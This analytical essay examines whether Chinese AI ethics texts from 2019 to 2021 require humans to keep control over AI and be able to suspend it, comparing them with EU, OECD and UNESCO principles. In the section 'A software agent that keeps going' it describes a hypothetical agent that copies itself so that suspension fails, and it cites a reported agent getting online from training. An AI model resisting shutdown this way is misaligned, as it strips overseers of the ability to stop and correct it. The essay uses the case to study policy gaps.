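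In Article 1, though, the alliance took a longer view, committing signatories to uphold freedom and dignity, put humans at the centre and "prevent artificial intelligence from weakening and replacing humanity's position". The last commitment is probably not about jobs, because Article 13 deals separately with retraining people whose jobs AI has replaced. Neither the Beijing drafters nor the expert committee wrote anything like it in 2019. But the alliance did not connect the warning with Article 5 or explain how AI might take humanity's place. Article 14, on future work, calls for continued research into the potential risks of AI development but does not mention more advanced systems.

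The Beijing AI Principles mention superintelligence but do not call for anyone to be able to stop it. The expert committee's official guidance mentions the risks of future AI without saying what they are. The alliance calls for human takeover, but apparently with present-day products in mind. Nobody in 2019 combined these into a requirement that people be able to take back control from a very advanced system.

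### What became of the pledge?

The alliance invited comments from its members and the public until 30 June 2019. It is uncertain whether Articles 1 and 5 survived the consultation. New America could not tell in June whether all the members would sign a final version. Danit Gal's Nesta essay, written after the Governance Principles came out, still discussed what the pledge would achieve "in the event that this joint pledge materialises". Gal was more interested in Article 10, under which companies would conduct ethical reviews and build up supervision of their industry, and thought it promised much stronger oversight than other ethics texts. The lines on takeover and on humanity's position are best treated as a proposal that a state-backed alliance was willing to publish, rather than a promise by Chinese companies.

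CAICT's 2021 white paper with JD Explore Academy recommends a cautious approach to AGI research. This goes further than the Beijing AI Principles, which encourage research into the risks of AGI but do not suggest any restraint in building it.

Members of the alliance, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, eventually signed safety commitments in December 2024. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, summarises them in its entry *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024). The commitments cover safety teams, rigorous testing of models, data protection, infrastructure security, transparency and safety research. The summary doesn't mention human takeover, but it is only two sentences long and could easily have left it out.

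In July 2025 Yu Xiaohui, head of CAICT and secretary-general of the alliance, presented an expanded version in Shanghai with Tsinghua University and other institutions. According to the technology news site IT Home, the additions included international cooperation and precautions against the risks of frontier AI, a subject missing from the 2019 draft. CAICT also planned to work with the signatories to disclose and test what they had done. The 2019 draft had relied on self-discipline and "society's supervision".

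## What does the 2021 text require when it says AI must always be under human control?

None of the 2019 texts gave people a right to stop an AI system. The expert committee added one two years later, in Article 3(4) of the Ethical Norms. Under the heading "Ensure controllability and trustworthiness", the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee asks everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI to see to it that:

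- humans have sufficient power to make their own decisions (充分自主决策权)
- they have the right to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides
- they have the right to leave an interaction with AI at any time
- they have the right to suspend the operation of an AI system at any time
- AI always (始终) remains under human control

### Rights and results

The character 权 (*quan*), which the committee uses four times in this sentence, can mean either a right or a power. A person can have one without the other. For example, a hotel guest whose door lock has jammed has the right to leave the room but not the power to do so. If Article 3(4) gives people only rights, a company could comply by never forbidding anyone to press the stop button, even if the button doesn't work.

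The last item on the list seems to rule that out. The committee uses the verb 保障, to safeguard, for the rights, as it does for users' rights in Article 16, but it uses 确保, to make sure, for control. The second verb concerns a result, so a system that does not respond to its stop button is not under human control, whatever rights its operator has.

Translators disagree about whether human control is a separate requirement. In the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's translation, people have these rights "to ensure that" AI stays under human control, so control is the purpose and the rights are the means. CSET's translation starts a new sentence there, which makes control a requirement of its own. The Chinese text has only a comma and allows both readings. A company that honours the rights has done all that the committee asks on the Montreal reading, but on CSET's it must also do whatever else is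 needed to keep AI under human control. The change of verb to 确保 favours CSET's reading only mildly, because in 2019 the committee had also used 确保 for a right (the right to know).

"Sufficient" is weaker than most English versions suggest. AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) has "full power for decision-making", and CSET's translation has "fully autonomous decision-making rights". Sufficient power leaves room to delegate some decisions, such as letting a spam filter sort email or a car brake before its driver can react. Requiring people to keep full power over every decision would rule these out. But the committee doesn't say how much power is sufficient, or whether some decisions, such as a prison sentence, are too serious to delegate.

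Article 3(4) also doesn't mention correcting a system, which people need to do when a useful system develops a fault. The closest term elsewhere in the Ethical Norms is 干预 ("intervene"), in Article 17.

### Who are the "humans"?

The text gives all these rights to 人类, which usually means humanity. Humanity as a whole cannot exercise them directly, so readers have to work out which people the committee had in mind, and the answer changes from one right to the next. Only an individual can decline a service or leave a conversation with a chatbot, but suspending a system takes somebody with access to its controls. "Human control" could belong to an operator, a government or the whole species.

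The neighbouring clauses don't settle what 人类 means here. In Article 3(1), it means the human species, whose welfare AI should advance. In Article 3(5), which gives 人类 final responsibility, it more likely means human beings as opposed to machines.

The 2019 Governance Principles offer a precedent for a more modest reading, in which 人类 ("humanity") could mean customers and other people whom a product affects. In Principle VI, the committee called for protecting 人类知情权, literally humanity's right to know. DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), which New America also hosts, translates this as "the human right to know", which sounds like treaty language. The National Governance Committee's own English version says only that "users of AI products and services and other stakeholders" should be informed of risks.

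Some of the press also read the 2021 text this way. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* opened with user rights and described the changes as giving users more control over AI systems online. Rebecca Arcesati, an analyst at MERICS, told the newspaper that the guidelines were a clear message to companies whose business depends on recommendation algorithms, but she also thought the Chinese state was thinking about existential risks.

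But in Article 16, which deals with customers, the committee writes 用户 (users). Suppliers must tell users that a product contains AI and give them a simple way to choose or leave its "AI mode". This repeats the right to exit in Article 3(4) but omits the right to suspend. If the two articles were about the same people, it is hard to see why the committee would have left that right out. More likely, any user may leave, while the power to suspend belongs to some human whom the committee does not identify.

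The committee can hardly have meant Article 3(4) literally, since any human could then suspend any AI system at any time, and a commuter could halt the software that runs the metro signals. Even so, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute thought the requirements would be "extremely burdensome" for companies.

### Suspend or terminate?

Article 3(4) says people may 中止 a running system, a verb that usually means "suspend". It is pronounced the same as 终止, "terminate", and differs from it by one character. China's Civil Code distinguishes the two. A party to a contract may suspend (中止) performance if it has good evidence that the other side is going bankrupt, while a debt ends (终止) once the debtor has paid it. CSET translates the verb in Article 3(4) as "terminate", but the AGORA and Montreal translations use "suspend", which is closer.

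The difference between suspending a system and shutting it down permanently matters less if the system obeys, because people who can suspend it at any time can suspend it again as soon as somebody restarts it. But the committee does not say who may restart a system, and Article 3(4) does not provide for withdrawing one permanently or deleting its data.

Suspension also has to be safe. A self-driving car that responds to the stop button by stopping dead on a motorway has followed the passenger's command but may kill the passenger. For such a machine, the right to suspend "at any time" would have to mean the right to begin a safe stop at any time, in this case by pulling over.

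In AGORA's English version, AI must always be under "*meaningful* human control", but the Chinese text has no equivalent of "meaningful". Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase in the debate over autonomous weapons to argue that a soldier who merely approves whatever the computer suggests isn't really in control. AGORA took the translation from the website of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Yi Zeng leads at the Institute of Automation. Yang's *Ethical A.I. in China* lists the Ethical Norms among the documents to which the centre contributed. The extra word may therefore show how one of the people behind the text understood it, but the translator may equally have used a familiar English phrase.

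### Who has to do what?

Article 3 applies to everyone, and the committee divides up the duties in later articles. Article 2 sorts activities rather than people, so one company can have duties under several headings.

| Activity | What it includes | Main duties that bear on control | Who could stop a running system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | strategy, regulation, standards, inspection | study potential risks, monitor them and set up early warning (Article 8) | officials, if some other law lets them order it |
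| Research and development | research, technology and product development | improve controllability (Article 12); avoid unethical research (Article 10) | the laboratory, while the system is on its own machines |
| Supply | production, operation, sales | offer an easy exit (Article 16); monitor systems, plan for emergencies and help others intervene (Article 17) | the company that runs the service |
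| Use | purchase, consumption, operation | respect other people's right not to use AI (Article 19); learn emergency handling (Article 22) | an operator with access to the controls, but rarely a consumer |

No article requires developers to build a way of stopping the system. In Article 12, which covers engineering, the committee asks for better controllability and for systems that "gradually" become verifiable, auditable, supervisable, traceable, predictable and trustworthy. This is hard to reconcile with AI "always" being under human control. A developer still making these gradual improvements complies with Article 12 but may be selling a system that people cannot reliably stop, in breach of Article 3(4).

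Article 17 comes closest to an instruction about stopping an AI system. Suppliers must draw up emergency mechanisms and ways to compensate for losses, monitor their systems, respond to users' feedback and prevent system-wide failures. They must also be ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in accordance with laws and regulations. These could be a customer, the police or a regulator, though the reference to the law suggests that not everyone who asks will qualify. If the supplier notices something wrong, the general duty to reduce losses would presumably lead it to step in, but the committee does not say at what point it must.

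Managers have the vaguest task. Under Article 8, they are to practice "bottom-line thinking", a Party expression for preparing for the worst, assess risks, give early warning and improve their capacity for 管控, management by an authority. They are to manage "ethical risk". An expert committee cannot give officials the power to switch off a company's servers, and under Article 7 managers must keep within the limits of their authority, so an official would need a legal basis outside the text.

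Article 19 requires users to respect people's right not to use AI, and Article 2 counts buyers as users. An employer that buys software to screen job applicants would therefore have to respect an applicant's preference for a human reader. Article 19 thus gives a right of refusal to people who never chose the product, which Article 16 does not.

Article 3(5) covers responsibility afterwards. Humans are finally responsible, and nobody may evade a review of their responsibility. An operator cannot blame the machine, even if it was out of control. But the committee again names only "humans", a term that covers the developer, the supplier and the operator, each of whom has a reason to blame the others. The committee asks for their responsibilities to be made clear but does not say what they are.

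The committee's chair, Xue Lan, said in an interview about the launch that the Ethical Norms gave companies a fairly clear standard and government departments an effective guide. His description fits the right to exit, because an inspector could quickly check for an exit button. It is harder to see what an inspector would look for to confirm human control.

### A delivery rider

China has more than 10 million delivery riders, and the apps they work for assign their orders and set their delivery time limits and pay. In 2020, a year before the Ethical Norms, the journalist Lai Youxuan published an article on riders "trapped in the system", after more than half a year of fieldwork. It went viral and set off a wide debate about algorithms and the control of labour, according to *控制之外* (2025), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*. The committee probably knew of that debate,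 but it did not mention workers in the Ethical Norms.

They should still apply. The legal scholar Xia Jianghao (2025), in *新就业形态中人工智能的法律规制*, counts automated dispatch among the uses of AI in this kind of work. The platform develops and runs the system, so it has the duties of both a developer and a supplier. The rider, who operates the app, is arguably a user.

A rider can decline the service or leave it at any time by logging off, which satisfies the exit rights but loses the rider the day's income. The committee's phrase "AI mode" in Article 16 suits a shopper, who can switch off personalised recommendations and go on shopping. A rider who switches off the dispatch system has no other mode to use unless the platform employs human dispatchers. Article 3(2) calls for alternatives for vulnerable groups "as needed", so a rider could try to argue that it applies.

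A delivery rider cannot suspend the dispatch system, and it would be strange if one rider could stop deliveries across a whole city. The platform's engineers presumably can suspend it, so the AI is under human control at all times, as Article 3(4) requires, but this gives the rider no more freedom. The clause is about people's control over machines, whereas many riders would complain about a company's control over them through a machine.

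Phoenix Tech's *美团推进算法治理优化* (2026) reports that Meituan, a delivery platform, reminds riders to rest after eight hours of working on orders and forces them offline after twelve. This is probably good for tired riders and other road users, but it takes a decision away from the rider. If "humans" in Article 3(4) means each individual, the cut-off is hard to reconcile with the words about autonomous decision-making. If it means people as opposed to machines, there is no difficulty, because people at Meituan made the rule.

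Recent changes have given riders more say, but not a way to stop the system. Zhao (2026) reports in *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* that by 10 November 2026, 18 large platforms in four industries had signed agreements on their work rules and algorithms, covering more than 25 million workers. Meituan and its rival Taobao Flash Sale no longer fine riders for late deliveries. Meituan deducts points instead, as on a driving licence, and riders who run low may have to take training or stop taking orders for a time. Platforms have also moved from mainly automated decisions about who is at fault towards human review. This change fits Article 3(4) better than anything else in the case because a person can now overrule the system.

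Government guidelines published in April 2026 would go further. They call on platforms to protect workers' rights to know about, take part in and choose the rules behind algorithms, and to hear from unions before changing how they assign orders or estimate delivery times, according to Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026). This is control that workers exercise together, over rules. Article 3(4) does not provide for it unless "humans" can mean a union. Zhao credits the agreements to the national trade union federation, following earlier guidance from regulators, and does not mention the Ethical Norms.

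### A software agent that keeps going

For the other case, suppose a retailer uses a software agent, a program that carries out long tasks by itself, to move its records to new servers over a weekend. A technician notices that the agent is deleting files and suspends it. But the agent had started a copy of itself so that an interruption would not spoil the job, and the copy carries on. The technician suspends the copy and finds another. Companies already have trouble stopping agents promptly. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop one that had got onto the internet from a training environment (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

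The exit right does not help here. The technician can leave the interaction, as Article 16 allows, but the agent goes on deleting files. The right to suspend helps a little more. The technician used it and the suspended process stopped, so the supplier might argue that it worked. But the committee does not define "AI system", so it is unclear whether the copies are part of the same system or new ones.

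The supplier's argument fails under the final demand of Article 3(4), that AI always be under human control. An agent that keeps deleting files after the technician has tried to stop it is not under human control, no matter how many other processes stopped. This holds only if the demand is separate from the rights listed before it, as it is in CSET's translation. On the Montreal reading, the technician had the right to stop the agent and used it, and so has no further complaint under the article.

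In Article 12, the committee lists controllability and predictability, which count against an agent that expects interruptions and plans around them. But in the same sentence it asks developers to strengthen a system's resilience, ability to adapt (自适应性) and resistance to interference, all of which such an agent has. The 2019 principles had the same problem with resistance to interference, and the committee still did not say that an authorised command to stop is not interference.

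Under Article 17, the supplier should have been monitoring the agent and must now help the retailer intervene. That could work well if the agent runs on the supplier's servers, where the supplier can cut off every copy at once. If the retailer has downloaded the model and runs it on its own machines, the supplier can offer little more than advice. Article 22 matters more in that case. Under Article 22, people who use AI should learn emergency handling, and a technician who knew where the agent could place copies might have found them all.

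If the same agent were still being trained in the laboratory, the emergency duties of Article 17 would not apply, because nobody would have supplied it to anyone yet. The articles on research and development cover self-discipline, data quality, transparency and bias, but do not mention an emergency plan. That leaves the general demand of Article 3(4), the gradual improvements called for in Article 12, and any early warning that managers have set up under Article 8. This gap matters in practice because OpenAI's agent was in training when it got out.

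The text can also be read more strictly. Article 10 tells developers not to carry out AI research and development that violates ethics, and Article 3(4) is one of the basic ethical norms that all AI activities must follow. Together, they would forbid anyone to build a system that people could not keep under control, a far stronger rule than either article sets alone. The committee never makes this connection, and it is doubtful that it meant to ban a line of research so indirectly. But the inference is short, and a Chinese researcher who wanted to argue for such a ban could start with these two articles.

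### What changed after 2019?

The last clause of Principle VIII in the 2019 principles, on agile governance, begins with the same eight characters, 确保人工智能始终 ("ensure that AI always"), as the final demand of Article 3(4) in the 2021 text. The expert committee completed the phrase in 2019 by saying that AI should develop in a direction that benefits humanity, and in 2021 by saying that it should be under human control.

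Human welfare and human control are separate aims, since a system can meet either one without the other. In 2021 the committee kept human welfare as the first basic norm listed, in Article 3(1), but it did not rank the norms, so it did not specify whether welfare or control takes priority.

In the 2019 text, "controllable" shared a heading with safety/security and was a quality that systems should gradually acquire. The 2021 text moved that language to Article 12, with a few additions such as predictability. Its new basic norm, Article 3(4), pairs "controllable" with "trustworthy" and consists largely of things that people may do. Unlike the 2019 principle, it can't be read entirely as a list of product features.

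The 2021 Ethical Norms drop the 2019 principles' call to study the risks of "more advanced AI of the future". Article 8 asks only for research into the potential risks of AI development. Article 5, which takes over the heading of agile governance, does not mention future systems and instead warns managers not to lose touch with reality or chase quick results. Article 3(6) asks people neither to underestimate nor to exaggerate ethical risks. These passages would fit a committee that had grown wary of speculation, but their wording is too general to prove it. The omission did not cancel the earlier call, since the committee presents the Ethical Norms as a way of carrying out the 2019 principles in detail.

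Without that call, it is less clear how far into the future "always" extends. 始终 literally combines "beginning" and "end", and the committee says twice in the Ethical Norms that ethics should cover the entire life cycle of AI. Read that way, Article 3(4) would require human control over each system from its design until its retirement. In the 2019 sentence, "always" came straight after a mention of future AI and plainly applied to it. If it still covered future AI in 2021, the committee was ruling out ever handing control to machines, however wise or capable they became. That would be a very large decision to put at the end of a sentence about leaving services and suspending systems.

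## Do the documents treat AI as a tool and put humans first?

Article 3(4) gives humans final authority over AI, at least on paper. It leaves open whether AI is only an instrument, with no standing or authority of its own (tool status), and whether humans rank above machines in moral status as well as in final authority (human primacy). Both views fit the three Chinese texts fairly well, but the drafters committed themselves to less than either view might suggest.

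### Is AI a tool?

The Governance Principles and the Ethical Norms, both by the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee, do not contain the Chinese word for "tool", 工具 (*gongju*). The English text of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* does not contain "tool" either. In *Beijing's AI Principles*, the blogger greentfrapp (2019), who worked from the Chinese original, noticed some mistranslations but no significant difference between the versions. This general impression is weak evidence about one word, though a translator would have had little reason to leave "tool" out.

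Whether the documents treat AI as a tool therefore has to be inferred, most obviously from their use of "serve". Under the Beijing principle "For Humanity", research and development should serve humanity. Under Principle I of the Governance Principles, AI development should serve the progress of human civilisation. Both principles apply "serve" to the development of AI, which people carry out. Even a statement that AI itself should serve humanity would not imply that it is a tool, since a nurse serves patients without being one. The committee dropped this use of "serve" in its 2021 Ethical Norms, where 服务 ("service") refers only to services that AI or its suppliers provide.

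Article 3(5) of the Ethical Norms offers better support for the view that AI is a tool. The committee calls humans the 最终责任主体, the subject that bears final responsibility. In Chinese philosophy and law, a 主体 ("subject") is the party that acts, as opposed to the object it acts on. The committee also uses the word more loosely for stakeholders and rights holders, but only for people or organisations, never for an AI system. Still, people can be responsible for things that aren't tools. Parents may have to pay for a window their child breaks, and employers often answer for their drivers' accidents. The word "final" also leaves room for someone or something else to bear part of the responsibility first.

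The most convincing sign that AI is treated as a tool is probably that the text describes it as an ordinary product, probably without the drafters thinking about it. Under Article 2, AI is something that people produce, sell, buy, consume and operate, and Article 15 bars suppliers from selling products that fall below quality standards. No article gives anyone a duty towards an AI system.

Some Chinese scholars explicitly call AI a tool. In November 2021, two months after the Ethical Norms came out, Zhang Zhaoxiang, Zhang Jiyu and Tan Tieniu argued in *人工智能伦理问题的现状分析与对策* that people should for now class AI as "a tool and not a subject" (工具而非主体). Zhang Zhaoxiang and Tan work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, as Zeng does.

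They start from the philosopher James Moor's scale of four classes of machine. Machines in the lowest class merely have ethical effects. Those in the second have safety or similar values built in by their designers, and those in the third can work out how to act from their own grasp of ethical rules. The highest class is full ethical agents, which have free will as people do. The scholars hold that whether something can be a subject and bear responsibility depends on free will, not on how well it functions, and they trace this position to Hegel's *Philosophy of Right*. Today's AI has no free will, even where it behaves much like a person, so they conclude that ethics need only deal with the lower three classes, as tools.

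This argument defines a tool very broadly, since a machine that weighed ethical rules and acted on its own conclusion would be as much a tool as a hammer. Zhang Zhaoxiang and his colleagues also limit the argument to "the current stage", and they mention growing calls to give machines some moral standing.

Zeng has made a similar argument based on understanding instead of free will. On 18 July 2023 he told the UN Security Council that current AIs are "all information processing tools that seem to be intelligent", according to the published statement, *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). According to the United Nations summary, his reason was that they have no real understanding. He concluded that people should not trust them as responsible agents.

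At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, called AI a "double edged sword" whose good or bad effects depend on how people use and regulate it, according to Xinhua's *UN envoy calls for AI balance of power* (2023). The comparison treats AI as a tool, though he did not use that word.

Zeng (2020), a set of slides from November titled *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, had already applied the point to China's food delivery riders. A dispatch system that tells riders to go faster does not understand what speeding up means to them, or that breaking traffic rules to meet a deadline may kill them. So at least one member of the expert committee had the riders in mind ten months before the committee issued the Ethical Norms. If the system cannot understand its own instructions, somebody who does has to be responsible for the result, which is roughly what Article 3(5)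 provides.

### What kind of relationship is "harmony"?

The committee described relations between humans and AI in terms people don't normally use for tools. In Principle I of 2019 it wanted AI development to promote 人机和谐, harmony between humans and machines, and in Article 3(1) of 2021 it expanded this to 人机和谐友好, "harmony and friendliness".

The 2019 heading, 和谐友好, doesn't specify who should be friendly to whom. The Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) posted an English version that translates it as "Harmony and Human-friendly", which makes friendliness something AI shows to people. By 2021 the committee had attached both words to 人机, "human-machine", which on its face makes friendliness mutual.

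The Beijing AI Principles use "Optimizing Symbiosis" only in connection with cooperation between institutions, but Zeng meant more by it. Danit Gal reports in the Nesta essay that Zeng was referring to harmony in Chinese philosophy, in which all forms of life evolve together instead of competing, and that he considered the idea especially relevant to relations between humans and machines. Machines are not forms of life, so Zeng is either speaking figuratively or expects that to change.

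Zeng's slides suggest the latter. In 2020 he drew a future in which machines become more human, humans become more like machines, and the two converge as "Super Intelligent Conscious Living Becomings". Another slide lists tools, partners and "Competitors/Enemies" as ways of seeing AI, and apparently attributes the last to most Western countries. Zeng also placed the world's visions of AI on a range from "Human Centric" to "Ecology/Cosmos Centric". He classed the Beijing principles and the expert committee's principles as AI for sustainable development, and reserved the label "human-centered" for others, such as Stanford and Japan.

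Zeng's later, undated slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, go further in both directions. He lists "No Giving Up of Meaningful and Sufficient Human Control" among the red lines for AI. But he also thinks aligning AI with human values is not enough, because those values must adapt to a society that people share with artificial beings. He hopes that AGI and superintelligence will come to resemble the *junzi*, the morally noble person of Confucian thought, and he asks on another slide whether human control could itself bring catastrophe. He evidently wants people to keep control without treating present human values as final. The slide on red lines also makes it a little more likely that he chose "meaningful", the extra word in his centre's translation of Article 3(4).

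It is unclear how much of this applies to the official texts. Zeng was one of several committee members, and 和谐 ("harmony") has a plainer meaning. Article 1 of the Ethical Norms states the aim of promoting fairness, justice, harmony and safety/security. It does not mention machines, and "harmony" there seems to mean a society that runs smoothly. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, notes that Hu Jintao, then China's president, promoted a "harmonious society" from 2004 and that the idea still matters in Chinese politics. The committee may have been adapting a familiar slogan to say that people and their machines should get along.

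Harmony does not imply equality either. Di Toro, a scholar of Chinese at the University for Foreigners of Siena, describes the five basic Confucian relationships, such as those between ruler and official or father and son. All five are hierarchical, and all carry duties both ways. A father can therefore live in harmony with his son and still be in charge, and the committee could likewise ask for harmony and human control in one article without contradicting itself. But a fully Confucian harmony would also give people duties towards AI, and neither of the committee's texts does.

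### Tools and partners in East Asia

People outside China also see AI as both tool and partner. *Perspectives and Approaches in AI Ethics* (Gal, 2019) places perceptions of AI and robots in South Korea, China and Japan on a spectrum from tool to partner, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In Gal's view, AI and robots are tools, but people increasingly see them as partners.

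Gal finds that Japan's official social principles for AI are moving towards the tool end of the spectrum, while Japanese society seeks out and builds robots that are more like partners. Gal also discusses an "Anthropomorphized Tools Paradox", which arises when people give human features to things they mean to use as tools. The spectrum measures how people perceive AI, so a country's place on it is a poor guide to what its ethics codes require, since people can be fond of a robot and still expect to be able to turn it off.

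Gal dated the comparison 7 June 2019, ten days before the expert committee published its principles. The later Nesta essay contrasts the principles' "human-machine harmony" with a global landscape of human-centred ethics, and calls the vision unique for its attention to how humans and AI shape each other. That was a fair reading of the June 2019 principles, which did not mention people stopping machines. It fits the Ethical Norms less well, because the committee added the demand for human control and called for a people-centred approach (以人为本, *yi ren wei ben*) in the same document as the line on harmony.

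Chinese officials now describe AI as a partner while insisting on human control. In August 2026 Sun (2026), the Foreign Ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, called AI "our partner and assistant in exploring the unknown" in *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*. He later repeated Xi Jinping's demand that AI always be under human control. He presumably did not mean an equal partnership, since an assistant takes instructions.

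### Oversight in the European, OECD and UNESCO texts

In April 2019, a few weeks before the Beijing principles, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Neither this group nor the Chinese committee had the power to make law. Unlike the committee, the group stated human primacy openly, writing that in its human-centric approach the human being enjoys a "unique and inalienable moral status of primacy" (quoted in Di Toro).

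The European group also separated forms of human oversight that the Chinese drafters ran together:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene while designing the system, and they monitor it in operation.
- **Human-in-command:** people oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider effects on society, and decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

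If a bank uses an algorithm to decide on loans, an officer who can step in on each application is in the loop, and staff who watch the pattern of decisions for signs of trouble are on the loop. Directors who can withdraw the algorithm from mortgages altogether are in command. The rights in Article 3(4) to refuse a service, leave it or suspend the system are closest to human-in-command. The article does not clearly give a borrower the right to have an officer check the decision, unless "sufficient" power to make decisions includes that right.

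The Chinese demand is more absolute, however. The European experts thought that putting a human in every decision cycle was in many cases neither possible nor desirable, and they allowed less oversight if testing and governance were stricter. The Chinese expert committee wrote "always" and provided for no such trade-off.

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries and do not include China, adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019, three days before the Beijing principles were released. The OECD principles call for safeguards such as a capacity for human determination, where these suit the context and the state of the technology. China does belong to the G20, whose ministers endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's in early June. The Chinese government had therefore endorsed "human-centred" AI about a week before the expert committee published its 2019 principles. The committee still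 left out 以人为本, the nearest Chinese equivalent, and only added it in 2021.

Human control was not yet a standard item in AI ethics codes, at least as Chinese researchers saw them. *Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) cites a study in which BAAI researchers analysed more than 20 well-known proposals and found these common themes: security and privacy, safety and reliability, transparency, accountability, and fairness. When the expert committee asked for constant human control in 2021, it went beyond what Huang, one of its members, had recently described as common ground.

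UNESCO's member states, including China, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in November 2021, two months after the Ethical Norms. Of these texts, it sets the most careful limits on handing decisions to AI. People may rely on AI in limited contexts, but the choice to cede control remains theirs, and as a rule they should not cede life-and-death decisions. Ultimate responsibility must always lie with people or legal entities such as companies, and states should not give AI systems legal personality. The Chinese committee never addressed legal personality, although Article 3(5) of the Ethical Norms suggests a similar position.

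### Di Toro's argument

Di Toro argues that all the major texts put human beings at the centre, with "meaningful nuances". The European texts assert human primacy. In a 2022 position paper addressed to all countries, China's Foreign Ministry calls for "people-centered" AI, but Di Toro finds "no mention whatsoever of human primacy" in it. Di Toro regards the European emphasis on primacy as a contradiction still present in a Eurocentric outlook.

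For the philosophy behind the comparison, Di Toro draws on the writer Song Bing, who argues that none of China's three main traditions, Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism, places humans at the top of the universe. Song thinks this has made people in China more relaxed about the rise of AI and robots, and wants the basic values of AI ethics to extend to other forms of existence, perhaps even "conscious" machines. Di Toro also cites the philosopher Li Chenyang, who thinks Confucianism could accept AI as a moral agent because it already recognizes degrees of moral attainment. Di Toro sees echoes of this "strong non-anthropocentrism" in Chinese official documents, citing the line in the Ethical Norms on harmony between humans and machines.

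The sentence about missing primacy concerns the 2022 position paper and can't be assumed to apply to the Ethical Norms. Di Toro quotes the statement in Article 3(5) that humans are finally responsible, but not the demand for human control in Article 3(4). Both provisions put humans above AI. If people may suspend any system at any time and AI may never escape their control, humans have the higher authority, whatever the committee thought about their place in the cosmos. Di Toro also interprets the Ethical Norms as presenting AI as a moral example for people. Article 3(6) calls for people to learn about the ethics of AI, and Article 3(5) calls for self-reflection, but neither describes AI as the teacher.

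None of the three Chinese texts states that human beings matter more than machines. 以人为本 ("people-oriented") comes closest, but under Hu Jintao it was a slogan about putting people's needs ahead of growth for its own sake, and it need not imply any comparison with AI. The one explicit ranking in Article 3(1) puts the public interest first, presumably ahead of private interests. Of the Chinese documents from these years, only the industry alliance's draft pledge, in New America's translation, mentioned protecting humanity's position against AI.

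Di Toro takes the documents' silence on whether humans rank above AI as a sign of a less human-centred philosophy. It could equally mean that the drafters thought the point too obvious to write down. They assign interests to people, society and the natural environment but never to AI, which fits the second explanation better. Omissions are also normal in such codes. Zeng counted at least 76 sets of AI principles worldwide by October 2020 and reported that none covered more than 70% of the detailed topics he tracked.

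The European sentence also contrasts less with the Chinese texts than it seems to. In the guidelines, the primacy of the human being extends over "the civil, political, economic and social fields", and the group was explaining why people have fundamental rights. This primacy protects a person against a government or company at least as much as against a machine. Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2021), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence in China and the European Union*, characterise the EU's strategy by its protection of fundamental rights, and China's by its focus on innovation and, more recently, on "common prosperity". The EU and Chinese texts may therefore differ more over individuals and the collective than over humans and AI.

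Zhang Zhaoxiang and his colleagues offer another explanation. They say the European guidelines start from conflict between AI and human rights, while the Governance Principles look for coordination among technology, people, law and social norms. Drafters who expect conflict have to say who should win, but those who expect coordination can leave the ranking out. Leaving it out did not commit Zhang and his colleagues to treating AI as an equal, since they also call it a tool.

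### Status, authority and responsibility

Human primacy can mean primacy in moral status, in authority or in responsibility, and much of the disagreement goes away once these are kept apart. A ship's captain, for example, has authority over passengers whose moral status is equal to his own. A dog's owner is responsible for its bite, whatever the moral status of dogs.

| Text | Moral status | Authority | Responsibility |
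|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | no ranking; AI should benefit humanity and nature | respect for human autonomy, but no power to override | developers should reduce risks |
| Governance Principles, June 2019 | no ranking; AI should conform to human values | gradually better supervision | shared by developers, users and those who receive AI's benefits |
| Ethical Norms, September 2021 | no ranking; a people-centred approach | AI always under human control | humans are finally responsible |
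| EU expert guidelines, April 2019 | human "moral status of primacy" | oversight in three forms, varying with the system | mechanisms for accountability |
| OECD principles, May 2019 | human-centred values, no ranking | capacity for human determination, suited to the context | those who develop and operate AI are accountable |
| UNESCO recommendation, November 2021 | human dignity; no legal personality for AI | humans decide when to cede control | always with people or legal entities |

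The Ethical Norms therefore assert human primacy in both authority and responsibility, while the 2019 texts clearly assert neither. The Beijing AI Principles even refer to making the *system* more "accountable", probably in the sense of traceable. Later Chinese guidance has kept to authority. *Guideline calls for human-centric AI* (Jiang and Shi, 2026) reports that a technical guideline of May 2026 emphasises "human leadership over AI systems".

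The committee therefore gives no reason for its "always." If AI were only a tool, that would be reason enough, since controlling a tool needs no justification. But the scholars who call AI a tool base this on today's machines lacking free will or understanding, and they leave open that later machines may have them. If AI one day stopped being a tool, a defender of permanent human control would have to argue either that people matter more than any machine, or that nobody could be sure enough of a machine's values to give up the power to stop it. The committee stated neither argument. Zeng, who treats human control as a red line but looks forward to conscious machines, seems to rely on something like the second.

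## Do the commitments express concern about loss of control?

The expert committee may have asked for constant human control because it feared that AI might escape its makers, because it distrusted technology companies, or because it wanted somebody to answer for accidents. Readers who worry about superintelligence tend to assume the first reason.

### What counts as loss of control?

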